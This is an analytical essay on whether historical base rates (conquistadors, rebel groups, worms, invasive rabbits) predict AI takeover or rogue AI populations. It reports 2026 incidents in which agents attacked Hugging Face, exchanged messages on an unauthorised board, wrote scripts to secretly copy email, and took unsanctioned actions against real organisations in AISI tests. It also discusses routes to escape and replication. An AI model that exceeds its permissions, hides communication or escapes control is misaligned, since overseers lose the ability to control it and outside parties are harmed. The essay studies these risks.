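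Registering forecasts was good practice, but Kokotajlo judged the results himself, mainly from William Prescott's 1840s histories of the two conquests. Historians still disagree about how much Cortés controlled in those months. Matthew Restall argues in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) that Montezuma remained in charge for most of them. A chance that may be as low as 10% is enough for "occasionally possible", but it also means that Cortés might well have lost without the epidemic.

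Barnett's second objection was that Afonso took trading ports rather than conquering civilisations. Kokotajlo answered that Afonso was still heavily outnumbered, and that Malacca was a city-state with a much larger population and army than his. Both points are fair, but the essay overstates Afonso's success. It has him completing his plan by 1513, but he failed to take Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513, and did not secure Hormuz until 1515. Of the five most important cities he attacked, he ended up holding three: Goa, Malacca and Hormuz. He was also the king's governor and commanded royal fleets, so he is a poor example of what the essay calls "non-state entities conquering states".

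The size of Cortés's force is also open to question. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors took part in the final assault on the Aztec capital, so the Spaniards made up between 0.5% and 1.2% of the army. This fits his view that conquerors win by gathering allies, but it also fits the view that the Aztecs' neighbours overthrew them with Spanish help. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs for decades before the Spaniards arrived.

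Barnett suggested that anyone who wanted a general lesson should survey military campaigns broadly instead of picking three. Ivan Arreguín-Toft's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2005) is close to such a survey. It covers 202 wars since 1800 in which one side was far stronger, and the weaker side won about 59 of them (29%). But this is a base rate for a different outcome, because the weaker side in such wars usually wins by making an invader go home, whereas Cortés and Pizarro were the invaders.

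### Expeditions that failed

After his talk, someone asked Kokotajlo whether any would-be conquistadors had failed. He guessed, without naming any, that "a half dozen to a dozen parties" had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. If that guess is right, his two American successes imply a success rate between 14% (2 of 14) and 25% (2 of 8), which is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that failures were few.

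Pánfilo de Narváez led two failed expeditions. In 1520 he brought an army to Mexico to arrest Cortés, who defeated him with a smaller force. In 1528 he landed in Florida with about 400 men, hoping to find a rich kingdom. Hunger, disease and Apalachee archers weakened the expedition, and most of the survivors, including Narváez, died after trying to escape along the coast in home-made boats. Four men reached Spanish Mexico in 1536.

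Hernando de Soto is a harder case for Kokotajlo, who attributes the conquests partly to the conquistadors' experience. De Soto had been with Pizarro in Peru. He landed in Florida in 1539 with over 600 men and took chiefs hostage, as Pizarro had done with the Inca emperor. But each chief ruled only a small area, so the next chief had no reason to obey. De Soto died of fever beside the Mississippi in 1542, and about half of his men got back to Spanish territory.

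Pedro de Alvarado, who had conquered much of Guatemala, took about 500 Spaniards to Ecuador in 1534 to seize the northern part of the Inca Empire. He lost many people in the Andean snow, then found that Pizarro's partners had arrived first. They paid him 100,000 gold pesos to leave. In Venezuela, the Welsers, a German banking family with a licence from the Spanish crown, sent repeated expeditions to look for a golden kingdom. An arrow killed their first governor, Ambrosius Ehinger, in 1533. His successor, Georg Hohermuth, marched inland with about 400 men and came back three years later with fewer than half of them.

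In Chile, Pedro de Valdivia founded Santiago in 1541 and pushed south into the lands of the Mapuche, who had no capital and no single ruler. The Mapuche killed him in 1553. Their leader, Lautaro, had been Valdivia's servant and had learned how Spanish cavalry fought. After another rising in 1598 the Spaniards abandoned seven towns, and the Mapuche stayed independent until the Chilean army occupied their land in the second half of the nineteenth century. Lautaro's success supports Kokotajlo's view that experience mattered, because the Spaniards did worse once their enemies had experience too.

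All of these belong in the reference class if the question is how often a small expedition that set out to conquer a region succeeded. The Portuguese defeat at Alcácer Quibir, Morocco, in 1578 does not belong, because King Sebastian led a royal army of around 17,000 men. He died there along with thousands of them. His defeat is evidence that Portuguese armies were not generally superior, but it provides little evidence about small forces.

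The table covers 18 of the better-known expeditions that claimed the Spanish crown's authority and set out between 1519 and 1540 to conquer part of the American mainland. An expedition counts as a success if its leaders or their successors ruled most of the region it set out to conquer within ten years.

| What the expedition met | Expeditions | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| A state or large kingdom | Cortés (Mexico), Alvarado (Guatemala), Pizarro (Peru), Jiménez de Quesada (the Muisca of Colombia) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
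| Many independent peoples | Ponce de León, Narváez and de Soto (south-eastern North America), Coronado (the south-west), Guzmán (western Mexico), the Montejos (Yucatán, three attempts), Ehinger and Hohermuth (Venezuela), Mendoza (Río de la Plata), Almagro and Valdivia (Chile) | 2 of 13 (15%) |
| Other Spaniards, already in possession | Alvarado (Quito) | 0 of 1 (0%) |
| All | | 6 of 18 (33%) |

The two successes in the second row are Guzmán's and the Montejos' third attempt. Counting Valdivia, who held central Chile but lost the south, would raise the total to 7 of 18 (39%). The list leaves out some smaller conquests in Central America and Colombia, which mostly succeeded, and small parties that disappeared without a record. A success rate between a quarter and a half is a reasonable guess.

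So the essay was wrong to suggest that there were few failures. Kokotajlo's later guess about their number was good, since the table has eleven clear ones, but hunger only partly explains them. The Maya, for example, drove the Montejos out of Yucatán twice.

He could still reply that most of the failed expeditions never found an empire to conquer, and that the conquistadors always won against empires. The first row supports this, and it is the right row for estimating how a state fares when a small, well-armed force arrives. But an estimate of an expedition's chances as it left port should use the bottom row, because Narváez and de Soto also expected to find a rich kingdom.

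However, four successes out of four are weak evidence for a high success rate. Even if the four cases had been independent, the exact 95% confidence interval would extend down to about 40%. They were not independent, since Alvarado was Cortés's lieutenant and Pizarro consulted Cortés before he sailed. Adding a case from outside the Americas also lowers the rate to 4 of 5 (80%). In the 1590s, a band of Spanish and Portuguese adventurers killed one king of Cambodia and helped install another, but their local enemies massacred nearly all of them in 1599.

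The difference between the first two rows may be the most useful result. A commenter on *predictions questions about conquistadors* urged Kokotajlo to look at where Europeans had failed, and suggested that the Maya held out better because they were already fragmented. Pizarro could give orders to an empire through one captive, which nobody could do in Yucatán or southern Chile.

### Possible and likely

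One success, such as Castro's landing in Cuba, is enough to show that something can happen. Kokotajlo's stated conclusion is only that kind of claim, and none of the objections above refutes it. The failed expeditions matter when someone uses the same cases to argue that a takeover is likely.

Proof that something is possible can still change an estimate of how likely it is. Suppose a reader gives a 50% chance to the theory that nobody can take over without being stronger than everyone else combined. If the theory is true, a small AI would fail. If it is false, she thinks such an AI would succeed 20% of the time. Her overall estimate is 10% (0.5 × 0% + 0.5 × 20%). If the conquistadors' victories convince her that the theory is false, her estimate doubles to 20%. To raise it further, she would need evidence about how often such attempts succeed, which three cases chosen because they succeeded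 can't provide.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance that power-seeking AI systems would go on to disempower humanity if they had already caused more than a trillion dollars of damage. Kokotajlo later called this "a mere 40%" and cited it as an example of why the conquistadors matter. The conquistadors are a good reason to raise the estimate if Carlsmith assumed that an AI must outmatch the whole world, but little reason to change it otherwise.

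These conquests were also much smaller than a takeover of the whole world, which no one has ever achieved. The Aztec Empire had several million people when the world had around 450 million, so Cortés conquered roughly 1% of humanity. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk, one reader asked why no empire had ever covered the world if each conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo replied that empires become harder to hold together as they grow, because of distance, language and weaker loyalty. Another participant estimated that large premodern empires tended to stop at around 60 million people, and that the Mongols, who reached about 110 million, split up within a generation. An AI might not face these limits, but the conquistadors' success isn't evidence of that, because none of them conquered enough people to reach them.

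In the same discussion, someone recalled reading that invaders had conquered India in 19 of 21 attempts (90%), "or something like that". This may not be a reliable estimate of the missing base rate, because nobody defined what counted as an attempt and chroniclers may have left out failed invasions.

### A catalogue of precedents

In January 2026 the economist James Miller published a much larger collection, which pairs thirteen ways a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people) could cause a catastrophe with dozens of precedents from history, biology and business. Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese reappear in the first part, so across the two works these are three conquests, not six.

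Miller wanted to show that fears about AI extend patterns that have already done serious harm, and the catalogue does show this. The Praetorian Guard, for example, auctioned off the Roman throne in 193, which shows that hired guards can take control of the ruler they protect. The range of cases also helps people who design safeguards, because it suggests failures they might not have thought to test for.

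But he also concludes that people are putting themselves into roles "that history has already shown to be fatally exposed". To support that, he would have to say how many people in those roles came to no harm. His section on mercenaries describes ten cases, and the hired force turned on its employer in nearly all of them. It omits the Swiss Guards, hundreds of whom died defending the palace of Louis XVI in 1792, and the Gurkhas, Nepalese soldiers who have served Britain since 1815. If 1,000 rulers had hired outside forces and only 2% had lost power to them, a writer would still have 20 examples to choose from.

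Researchers could estimate base rates for some of these cases. Miller cites the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese militia that the government built up to fight rebels. It went to war with the regular army in 2023. The political scientists Sabine Carey, Neil Mitchell and Will Lowe have listed 332 pro-government militias active between 1981 and 2007. Counting how many of them later fought their own governments would show whether the Sudanese case is typical.

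The catalogue also uses insurgents as a model for AI. Miller argues that revolutionaries with very different ideals, including the Bolsheviks, Castro's movement and the Chinese Communist Party, all hurried to control the army, the police and the press, and that an AI with almost any large goal would have the same reason to seek power. Every movement he names took over a state. A movement can't take over a state without taking power, so these cases would look the same even if most movements had no such aim. The Zapatistas, who rebelled in southern Mexico in 1994, have since run their own communities and disclaimed any wish to govern the country. The combos of Medellín avoid confronting the state because confrontation is bad for business. Guevara's band in Bolivia, however, sought national power and failed to get it. That case supports Miller's claim about what revolutionaries seek, but counts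 against any suggestion that they usually succeed.

Anyone who cites the Sinaloa Cartel as a forecast for rogue AI likewise has to account for the rest of the 543 Mexican armed groups that Crisis Group counted, only nine of which became major traffickers.

Miller's example of the rabbits that overran Australia, a small introduction that came to dominate an ecosystem, already has a record of failures. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves et al., 2022) traced the invasion to about two dozen animals that Thomas Austin, a settler, imported in 1859. Settlers had brought in rabbits some 90 other times without starting an invasion, so the success rate was roughly 1 in 91 (about 1%) per shipment. The failures also pointed to a cause, since most of the earlier rabbits were tame while Austin's had wild ancestry. Nobody could have noticed that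 difference by studying only Austin's rabbits.

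## Whether armed-group base rates apply to rogue AI populations

A rogue AI population would multiply as rabbits do, but it might also live off crime like a cartel or fight a government like a rebel group, and each comparison gives a different base rate. About 1 in 91 shipments of rabbits to Australia (1%) started an invasion. Of the 543 armed groups that Crisis Group counted in Mexico, nine (1.7%) became major traffickers. Of the 1,274 pairings in Rubin and Malone's sample, 78 (6.1%) reached 1,000 battle deaths in a year. Anyone estimating how often rogue AI populations would become powerful has to choose one of these figures or explain why none applies.

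### The reference class problem

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing which group's base rate to apply to a case the reference class problem. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, so his chance of benefiting is at most 10% based on the rate for English people and 90% based on the rate for people with tuberculosis. A count of English people with tuberculosis would resolve the conflict, but someone could then narrow the class by age, then by diet, until it contained only Smith.

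Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem affects rival theories of probability as well as those that define it as frequency. Someone who treats probability as a degree of belief, for example, may follow a rule for turning evidence into beliefs, and the rule will need a reference class. If she follows no such rule, her probabilities are no guide to anyone else. Hájek's answer is that probabilities are always conditional on a description. Smith has one chance given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis. These don't contradict each other, but Smith still has to decide which one to act on.

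According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025), people who make many predictions can get some help from statistics because they can compare their predictions with outcomes in many different subgroups. That doesn't help with a single case, and nobody has a record of rogue AI populations to check predictions against. We can only ask what each candidate base rate is conditional on.

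### Rebels, worms and rabbits

Rebel groups resemble rogue AI populations mainly in that both have an opponent trying to destroy them. They have to hide, find resources and change their plans. The 6.1% figure comes from groups that faced these conditions, but those groups also had human members, who take time to recruit. Gangs are a better match if the AI population mostly seeks income, since most gangs avoid confronting the state.

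Computer worms are programs that copy themselves onto other people's machines. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected about 75,000 servers, most of them within ten minutes. It then ran out of machines with the flaw it exploited, and administrators stopped it by blocking its traffic and installing a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier. Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that worms, viruses and other cybercrime cost trillions of dollars a year but are largely manageable. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't give us a base rate, because nobody counts the worms that never spread. An AI agent might also be able to look for a second flaw when someone fixes the first, which a worm like Slammer can't do.

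Ecologists have base rates for invasive species. Mark Williamson's "tens rule" holds that roughly 1 in 10 imported species escapes into the wild, 1 in 10 of those establishes itself, and 1 in 10 of those becomes a pest, or 1 in 1,000 overall. But for vertebrates moved between Europe and North America, Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer found that about half succeeded at each step. So even within biology, the base rate depends heavily on which species are counted.

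Another possibility is that AI belongs to no existing class. In *Is AI becoming feral?*, Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez propose the word "feral" for something that was once tame and has become worse than wild. They argue that standard risk analysis can do harm once a system has moved outside the class of events it was built on, because familiar tests create false confidence. They therefore recommend interventions that people can monitor and reverse. The advice is sensible, but their historical cases have the flaw that Geddes described. They discuss printing, which fed the upheavals of the Reformation, and the telegraph, which they connect to financial crashes, but no technologies that stayed tame, so the cases can't show how often a technology turns feral.

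In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt replied to the general objection that the present is too different from the past for base rates to apply. He counted 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade, or about a 2% chance of such an event each year. People introduced many technologies in those centuries, and none directly caused one of these events, so he thinks novelty alone is a poor reason to discard the base rate. He also found that many catastrophes and extinctions were caused by self-replicating organisms that their victims had no defence against, or by groups of people acting together, and AI could resemble both.

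Steinhardt used a curve fitted to past catastrophes to estimate a 5% chance (0.2% a year) of an event that kills 10% of humanity in the next 25 years. He then added 10 percentage points for AI, based on his own judgement. His method is still useful here because forecasters who use it must state which differences from past cases matter and by how much.

### What a difference can change

Differences between rogue AI populations and armed groups can change the chance that an attempt succeeds, the number of attempts, or the correlation between attempts. Data on armed groups bear mostly on the chance that an attempt succeeds.

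### Why most would probably fail

New armed groups usually fail because someone finds them, they run short of resources, or a much stronger opponent attacks. A new rogue AI population would face the same problems, and each would make any given attempt less likely to succeed.

Software leaves traces, but developers don't always notice them quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test in July 2026, and its staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. That same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI noticed only on the 19th. A week's delay would be short in a guerrilla war, but software can do a great deal in that time.

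A rogue AI population that escaped would have to rent or steal access to chips powerful enough to run a large model. It would also face companies with newer models and far more computing power.

The case for the base rate is stronger because attempts in populations as different as Ugandan rebels, Montreal gangs and imported rabbits mostly failed early. Small newcomers in a hostile environment usually lose. There are exceptions, such as the vertebrates that succeeded half the time at each step, especially when nothing in the new environment has adapted to the newcomer.

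### Copies and recruits

To grow, a rebel group has to find and persuade recruits, while an AI population needs only a suitable machine for each new copy. Faster growth makes each attempt more likely to succeed. In the birth–death model, a one-cell group with a small advantage has a 1 in 6 chance of lasting indefinitely. If copies of an AI system replicate ten times for every shutdown, a single copy has a 9 in 10 chance. But a population that grew this fast would attract attention and probably use up the machines it could reach, so its growth would slow.

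Some AI populations could also start large. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that 1,206 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. Lewis's threshold for a viable rebel group is 100 troops. A population that begins with a thousand copies skips the stage at which most armed groups fail, which again raises the chance that each attempt succeeds. The comparison overstates the agents' strength, though, because OpenAI could switch off any base they had.

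There could be far more attempts by rogue AIs than by rebels. Few people decide to risk their lives founding a rebel group, but companies and individuals start AI agents constantly. If there were a billion agent runs in a year and one in a million led to an escape attempt, there would be 1,000 attempts that year, compared with the 1,198 groups that Rubin and Malone studied over 43 years.

Those 1,000 attempts would not be independent, because copies of one model have the same abilities and weaknesses. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success and the outcomes were independent, at least one success would be nearly certain. If the attempts came from ten models, and all the copies of a model succeeded or failed together, the chance of any success would be under 10%, but one success would mean about a hundred copies had succeeded.

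The chance of success per attempt changes as each side learns. Suppose 100 populations arise one after another, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. If each failure raises the next population's chance by a twentieth, the hundredth has a chance of about 12.5%, and the overall chance is 93%. If instead the defenders learn more from each failure, and the next population's chance falls by a twentieth, the overall chance is 2%. Human groups learn too, as the Mapuche did from the Spaniards, but AI agents can leave complete instructions for one another. In AISI's test, later agents found and reused accounts and materials left by an earlier one. Defenders can also share what they learn, and one patch can protect millions of machines. We can't tell from the base rate for armed groups which side would learn faster, which is probably the most important thing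 to find out.

### Machines that belong to someone else

Unlike rebels, who can grow food in a forest, an AI system needs electricity, data centres that other people own, maintain and can switch off, and factories that make new chips. This lowers the chance that any one attempt succeeds. It also makes the outcomes of different attempts more correlated, because a few companies own much of the hardware and one decision by a cloud provider could end many populations at once.

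Steinhardt's account of extinctions suggests a further limit. Most predators don't wipe out their prey, partly because they starve when the prey becomes scarce. The predators that do wipe out their prey have other things to eat. An AI population that needs people to generate its electricity is like a predator with only one kind of prey, at least until it can run power stations and chip factories without people.

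A rogue AI population would need more than the ability to copy itself. The blog Live in the Future describes a May 2026 test in which the research group Palisade instructed agents to replicate. An Anthropic model usually succeeded, but the target machines were deliberately insecure and already had suitable hardware. An escaped population would have to find such machines and then keep them, and the test didn't measure either ability.

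The table uses invented numbers to show how much depends on the combination.

| Case | Attempts | Chance per attempt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty armed groups | 30 | 1% | 26% |
| A hundred times as many attempts | 3,000 | 1% | nearly 100% |
| The same, but each a hundred times less likely to succeed | 3,000 | 0.01% | 26% |
| 3,000 attempts in ten sets, each set sharing one fate | 3,000 | 1% | 10% |

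Someone who accepts the armed-group figure for a single attempt could reasonably reach any of these answers. The base rate is useful evidence that a particular small population would probably fail, but poor evidence that all such populations would.

Even the figure for a single attempt may not hold for long. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of misbehaving agents could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, within 6 to 12 months. His forecast isn't based on a count of attempts. But if abilities are improving that quickly, failed attempts in 2026 are weak evidence that attempts in 2027 will also fail.

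### The Rogue Replication scenario

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) gives dates and numbers for how a rogue AI population might grow. The forecast is a variation on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In Ånestrand's version, a developer releases a capable model in mid-2026 for anyone to download. Some people run it carelessly, and others deliberately send out copies with money and instructions to replicate. About 100,000 instances are running by November. A stronger model then leaks, and the number reaches about a million by April 2027.

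Growing from a single copy to 100,000 in five months takes about 17 doublings, or one every nine days. Growing from 1,000 copies takes fewer than seven, or roughly one every three weeks. The tenfold rise over the next five months means doubling about every 45 days, so growth is already slowing. When a reader suggested the effects would be larger, Ånestrand replied that models of this size need too much hardware for the population to exceed a few million.

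Of the 100,000 instances, 70% exist to earn money, 20% to wage cyberwarfare, 7% for miscellaneous purposes and 3% to cause destruction. Many of the money-earning instances still send their earnings to the people who launched them, and the cyberwarfare instances start out with state resources. Most of this population therefore has something like a sponsor. Sponsored armed groups escalated to civil war much more often than others. A stricter definition of "rogue" that excluded the two largest categories would leave 10,000 instances. Even that figure can't be used as the number of attempts, because the instances are copies and not separate populations.

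By early December 2026 there appeared to be no public evidence of a rogue AI population. In October, Sourbut had distinguished four types of rogue activity. AI agents had already broken into other people's systems and out of their own containment, but full escape and the infiltration of organisations by AI insiders were still hypothetical.

Reports from November don't change this. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them. The same month, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic. The US homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suspicion that a superintelligence was responsible, but IBTimes UK reports that investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults.

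The July attack on Hugging Face came closest to producing a rogue AI population. About 700 of the 1,206 agents (58%) took part, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell said they also took control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. They acted outside human control for some days, which meets half of the definition of a rogue AI population. But they were trying to do well in a test, and no public account describes them moving to other hardware and paying for it themselves.

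A rogue AI population that hid successfully would be missing from the record, as undetected bribery is. In the scenario, someone at a cloud company notices a rogue AI renting its machines and sells access to the model instead of reporting it. Still, 100,000 instances of a large model would need so much hardware that someone would probably have reported them. The scenario's date for mass replication was almost certainly too early.

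Other things happened sooner than forecasters expected. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, told Axios in September that "we undersold how misaligned AIs would be this early". A forecaster who updates on the missing 100,000 should update on this too. It suggests that what held back rogue AI populations in 2026 was less the behaviour of AI systems than their limited ability to keep themselves running elsewhere.

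Counting scenarios does not give a base rate either. In a related post, *What if Agent-4 breaks out?*, Ånestrand compared several scenarios in which AI systems escape and replicate, but said he was not judging which was most plausible. Writers chose these scenarios because they include an escape.

### Incidents that someone noticed

Public lists of AI incidents have survivorship bias too. A case becomes public only if someone detects and discloses it, so the most capable and careful agents are the most likely to be missing.

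Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists breaches from 2026 and notes that many occurred during evaluations. This may be because agents misbehave more in difficult tests, or because testers keep and read transcripts, which ordinary users seldom do. Disclosure also takes time. Anthropic announced four incidents between July and September, but its models' unauthorised access had begun by April, so a count made in June would have missed those early cases.

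Volunteers have found signs of agent activity that companies had not announced. After researchers reported that thousands of agents had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board, a German AI researcher gave their data to his own agent and had it search for similar names and phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he and other volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. OpenAI had acknowledged only the wiki. Most of the finds were a handful of posts, and much of the activity is unconfirmed. This kind of search finds agents that write like those already caught, so it would miss a group that writes differently.

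The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, about 8% more than the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. The count does not adjust for the number of agents in use. If that number grew by more than 8% between March and August, incidents per agent fell. The period also includes the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack, after which more people were probably looking for incidents and reporting them.

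The count may also be too high, because some of the 14 websites may have nothing to do with escaped agents. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism. The word also covers both agents that cheat in a test and agents that set out to live independently. A list that combines them will make the second kind look much more common than it is.

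### Ten runs out of 122

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes further cases that two testing organisations reported on 4 August 2026. One of the organisations, AISI, included the total number of runs, which the public lists lack. It had given seven models a cybersecurity challenge in 122 runs. After the alert, its staff reviewed all 122 and found that agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 (8.2%).

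| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 19 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate would be about 4% to 15% if the runs had been independent, but they were not. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and some later agents built on materials it had left. The difference between the models is also what one would expect if copies of a model tend to behave alike, although the reuse of those materials could explain part of it.

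The 8.2% was measured under unusual conditions. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task by legitimate means, though agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and it is checking its older tests for cases it may have missed.

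These figures measure misbehaviour, not survival or growth. An agent that takes one forbidden action and stops when the run ends counts the same as one that could have kept itself running for a year. AISI reports that no agent tried to break out of its isolated test environment, so the test can't show how often an attempt would succeed. It would be a mistake to count the result as 0 successes in 122 attempts and use the rule of three to set an upper limit of about 2.5%.
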